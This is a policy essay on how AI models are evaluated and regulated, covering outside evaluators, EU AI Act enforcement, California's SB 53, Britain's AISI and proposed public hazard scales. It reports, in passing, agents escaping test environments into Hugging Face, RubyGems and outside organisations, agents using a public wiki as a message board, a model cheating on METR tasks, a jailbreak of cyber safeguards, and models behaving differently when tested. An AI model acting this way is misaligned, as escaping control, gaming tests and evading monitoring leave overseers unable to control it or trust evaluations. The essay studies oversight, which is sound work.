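The companies' main reply is that only they have the necessary expertise and access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, with outsiders confirming results and adding expertise where appropriate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the best technical reason for this. A model's performance depends heavily on its "harness", the software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. An evaluator with a poor harness may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

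Computing budgets also affect test results. When AISI let models process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million in simulated cyberattacks, performance rose by up to 59% and was still improving at the limit. An outside group that could afford only 10 million tokens would have underestimated the danger.

But AISI is itself an outside evaluator, and OpenAI's other examples show outsiders doing expert work. AISI's testers built their own harness and found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but reduced the estimate to about 6 hours after its reviewers noticed that the model had cheated on some of the tasks.

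The argument that outside evaluators lack access is therefore much stronger than the argument that they lack expertise, and companies can solve the access problem themselves. OpenAI already shows some evaluators its models' reasoning and advises them on how to draw out the models' full abilities. Developers will probably have to keep running most routine tests, because they have the computing power and can test a model every day during training. Outsiders could choose some of the tests, repeat a random sample of the company's own, and publish their verdict on whether the model passed.

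It is easier to make evaluators financially independent of a developer than to guarantee them access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no Anthropic shares. However, OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work on site and decides on each request for further access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but it still has to negotiate the details with OpenAI, at about the time it reports on how good OpenAI's tests are.

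## What regulators do with these frameworks

A developer usually decides whether outside evaluators get more access to its models or staff, but the law gives some public bodies more power. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. California can punish a company that breaks its own safety framework. Britain tests models only with the companies' consent.

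### The EU's first months of enforcement

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Companies can choose to comply by following the EU Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign the Code, but it has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

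Signatories send their safety frameworks, reports on their most capable models and reports of serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups object that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

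Two incidents show how much depends on what a company chooses to report. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Researchers then revealed that in May, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

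The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but leaves unclear how serious an incident must be. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the company first judges whether a breach is serious. The AI Office may therefore not hear of one that the company considers minor.

The Commission has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

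| Power | Article of the AI Act | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | 92 | None |
| Order safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None |
| Impose fines | 101 | None |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company also risks a fine if it gives false or incomplete answers or refuses access to a model.

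The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers when these aren't enough, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

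In October, the AI Office looked into that summer's escapes of AI models from test environments, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

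The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic may lead to the first formal investigations under these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

An investigation would have to determine whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both escapes happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures.

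Both companies signed a code under which they assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. This lets the Commission compare what the companies did with what they said they would do. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act and can't extend the law to activities that the Act exempts. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a model on sale more tightly than the same model in a laboratory with its safeguards switched off, which may be its most dangerous configuration.

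Staffing also limits the AI Office. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, and the Commission had proposed adding 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 new staff joined those two teams, the teams would have only 110 people.

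Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI occupies six people for four months, or 24 person-months, which gives a rough idea of the work involved. At that rate, assessing 30 companies would take 720 person-months, more than the 456 that a safety team of 38 has in a year. Assessing only the seven companies listed above as signatories of the safety chapter would take 168, a little over a third of the team's time. This supports the advice of Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, whom Soares interviewed, that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

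The AI Office also gets help from other bodies. By September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The EU plans to have more testing capacity of its own by 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. Until then, the Commission can demand models that it lacks the capacity to examine fully.

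### California and the company's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million.

| Subject | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|
| Framework | Publish how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests models against them, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects model weights; review the framework every year |
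| Release | Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the assessment of catastrophic risk |
| Internal use | Explain how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, and send the state a summary of its assessments, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

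The company sets its own thresholds, but it has to follow the framework it publishes. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework. By comparison, the maximum EU fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, so in California the embarrassment of a public case might matter more than the fine.

This arrangement makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer risks a penalty if it commits to delaying a release above a stated test score and then releases anyway, but it can defend almost any decision if it has committed only to "appropriate measures". xAI (2025) states that its framework complies with SB 53. Stelling and colleagues had scored an earlier version at 16%, so the law probably sets a much lower standard than theirs.

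The law's definitions also exclude some harms and incidents. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model's bad medical advice killed 60 people in 60 separate cases, the harm wouldn't qualify. Most kinds of critical incident count only if someone was harmed. A break-in that injured nobody would usually count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, and if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Many of the escapes in the summer of 2026 might therefore not have to be reported.

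*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed study of how to carry out SB 53. Singer and colleagues see the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later rules. They warn that regulating early may entrench the wrong policies, while regulating late may leave people exposed to serious harm. To address this, the law relies on companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims.

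Singer and colleagues think California still has much to do on the second half. It needs a stronger system of outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates its own research. The state also has to decide how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports.

Since finishing the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The contributors' range of experience makes the report well informed, but their new jobs are relevant when weighing its recommendation to trust companies with the design. New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks similar to California's, so a weakness in California's model could spread.

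### Britain's tests by consent

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models without a legal power to compel access. Wired-Gov reports that in May 2024 a Commons committee was concerned at suggestions that the institute couldn't access some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access after agreeing to such tests at a 2023 summit, as Rowe describes in *MPs on AI*.

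Access has since improved, at least at the leading companies, and AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Companies have good reasons to cooperate with skilled testers, who find flaws before attackers do and whose approval reassures customers. A legal power alone wouldn't have given Britain people who could do this work.

Voluntary testing is least reliable when a company expects a bad result. A developer in a hurry can offer access to the finished model a week before launch, or to the public version only, and AISI has to accept this or test nothing. Most of the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named in *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026 involve this reliance on companies' consent. Britain has no general controls on training or internal deployment, and companies don't have to provide evidence of safety before release.

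Explaining the government's reluctance to regulate, a government witness told a UK Parliament committee that "static forms of regulation" may suit AI poorly. The witness described building up AISI first, then regulating quickly where things go wrong. In a June 2026 Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer attributed Britain's hesitation to fear of impeding growth, noted that the government was nonetheless legislating on cybersecurity, and asked why AI safety should be different.

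A narrow law could address the committee's gaps without setting any safety levels. It might require companies above a certain size to give AISI access when they begin large-scale internal use and again before release. AISI could keep changing its tests, and the companies could no longer choose when to give it access.

### Scales that governments have written

Canada has used a public scale for its own automated decisions for years. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting such a system into use. It is a questionnaire about matters such as the purpose of the system, the data it uses, the people it affects and whether its effects are reversible. The answers earn points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four levels:

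| Level | Impact score |
|---|---|
| I | 0–25% |
| II | 26–50% |
| III | 51–75% |
| IV | 76–100% |

A second set of questions covers safeguards. The tool deducts 15% from the impact score if a department earns at least 80% of the available points on these questions, and otherwise deducts nothing. The deduction can change what the department must do. For example, a system with a score of 55% is at level III, where a person must make the final decision, but the deduction lowers it to level II, where the system may decide without direct human involvement.

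This rule relies on a total score, so many harmless answers can offset a serious one. The department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire. Still, departments answer the same questions and must publish their results, so outsiders can compare them, which they can't do with most companies' risk ratings. The scheme works partly because a department knows what decision its system will make, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use.

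China's framework covers much more, and the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued a new version every year since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inherent in AI models, those that arise in applications, and secondary effects on society, and it matches each group with technical countermeasures. It gives separate guidance for developing models, building and deploying applications, operating them, and using them. One appendix sets out principles for grading risks, and another deals with AI agents. The preface warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, possibly beyond what people can predict or control.

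Version 2.0 of the framework, from 2025, grades risks in five tiers based on where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. AI applications that design pathogens belong in the top two tiers, "major" and "especially major", according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). Because the tiers apply to applications, the same model can be low risk in a translation service and high risk in a biology laboratory. This is sensible for everyday harms but awkward for a model that anyone can download and use for either purpose. The framework is guidance, so a tier doesn't in itself impose a legal duty.

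*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, takes speed and reversibility into account. It recommends responding quickly to harms that are frequent and spread fast, and monitoring those that build up slowly. For widespread harms that are hard to reverse, it recommends tests before deployment, thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. The report gives no formula for sorting risks into these groups, but the groups would at least keep slow social harms from being overlooked in favour of faster dangers.

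Qiao and colleagues also examined public information on how well 24 countries have prepared for advanced AI. Most did better on institutions than on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Any scale that depends on past accidents will have little data to use in the other countries.

### A hazard scale for American AI

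The United States has no common federal scale that the public can see. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models but chose not to publish it. Judges, insurers and customers can't use an unpublished framework, though officials can.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a public alternative in which NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies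 that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

The three parts depend on one another. Without common levels, regulators have nothing definite to require, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts find it harder to decide who is liable. The proposal is modeled on two US systems, the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

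The nuclear categories depend largely on how much of each radioactive substance a facility holds. Each substance has a threshold quantity T. A facility with amounts q of several substances adds up the fractions and reaches the category if

q₁/T₁ + q₂/T₂ + … + qₙ/Tₙ ≥ 1

A facility with 60% of the threshold for one substance and 50% of the threshold for another has a sum of 1.1, so it falls in the category even though neither substance would have put it there alone. The same formula would catch an AI model that sits just below every threshold, but assessors can't use it because AI risk is rated on ordinal scales. Being 60% of the way to a biology threshold has no fixed meaning on such a scale, and nobody knows how to add it to 50% of the way to a hacking threshold.

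Biosafety levels are a closer match because they depend more on judgement. The choice among the four levels depends on how easily an organism infects people, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists, and what the laboratory plans to do with the organism. Experts can disagree about a particular organism, but they can draw on decades of experience with infections, and they know that certain air filters and sealed rooms will contain it.

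AI has no comparable record of accidents, and its safeguards are much less dependable because a newly published jailbreak can defeat a filter that worked the day before. The hazard is also less stable, since new tools can make the same model more capable. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, unlike a sample of plutonium being weighed.

The biological analogy fits AI well in one respect. Biosafety levels mainly govern work inside the laboratory, long before any product reaches the public, and the summer's escapes happened at the same stage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models which broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full hacking ability. An AI version of a biosafety level would require stronger isolation for that kind of test whether or not the company planned a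 release, so it would cover activity that the EU's research exemption may leave out.

Six months is enough time to agree on a few broad levels, since several companies' frameworks already describe similar dangers from biological weapons and cyberattacks. Agreeing on tests that consistently sort models into those levels would take longer. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* raises this problem about Anthropic's early safety levels. It questions whether a definition such as "thousands of deaths" can become an indicator that different observers measure and interpret in the same way.

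### Public scales or company scales

The case for letting companies write their own levels is that AI changes too fast for officials to keep up. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated research several times since October 2024, and some of the changes fixed real mistakes. A law with the 2024 wording might still bind every company to it. Companies also have the models, the test results and many of the people who understand them. Different frameworks let regulators see which approach works before they impose one on everybody. OpenAI wants governments to start with agreed safeguards and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

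The first argument for public scales comes from the same revisions, since a company that can correct a bad threshold can also raise an inconvenient one. Several companies have dropped or weakened promises to pause. Company levels are also hard to compare because OpenAI sets levels for hacking and Anthropic doesn't. Most importantly, the people at risk have no say in how much risk a company accepts for them.

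The developers no longer defend a purely voluntary system. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that transparency alone isn't enough for advanced AI. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on emerging industry standards but keep authority over the requirements. Using those standards would save time, but it would also give the companies that wrote them early influence over the law.

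Much of the disagreement is about which parts of a framework to set in law. A government can legislate what each level means and which safeguards it requires, and let a technical agency replace the tests as models improve. For example, the law could define a level for models that help novices make known pathogens, and list the safeguards required at that level. If models learned to pass the agency's test by memorising the answers, the agency could change the test within weeks without any change to the law.

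Government testing only works if the agency can keep its tests up to date. An underfunded agency might leave an easy test in place for years, and companies would hold a government certificate that means very little. When companies write their own levels, the corresponding failure is that they move a threshold whenever a model gets close to it. Outsiders can notice and criticise an outdated test more easily than a moving threshold, provided the government publishes the test.
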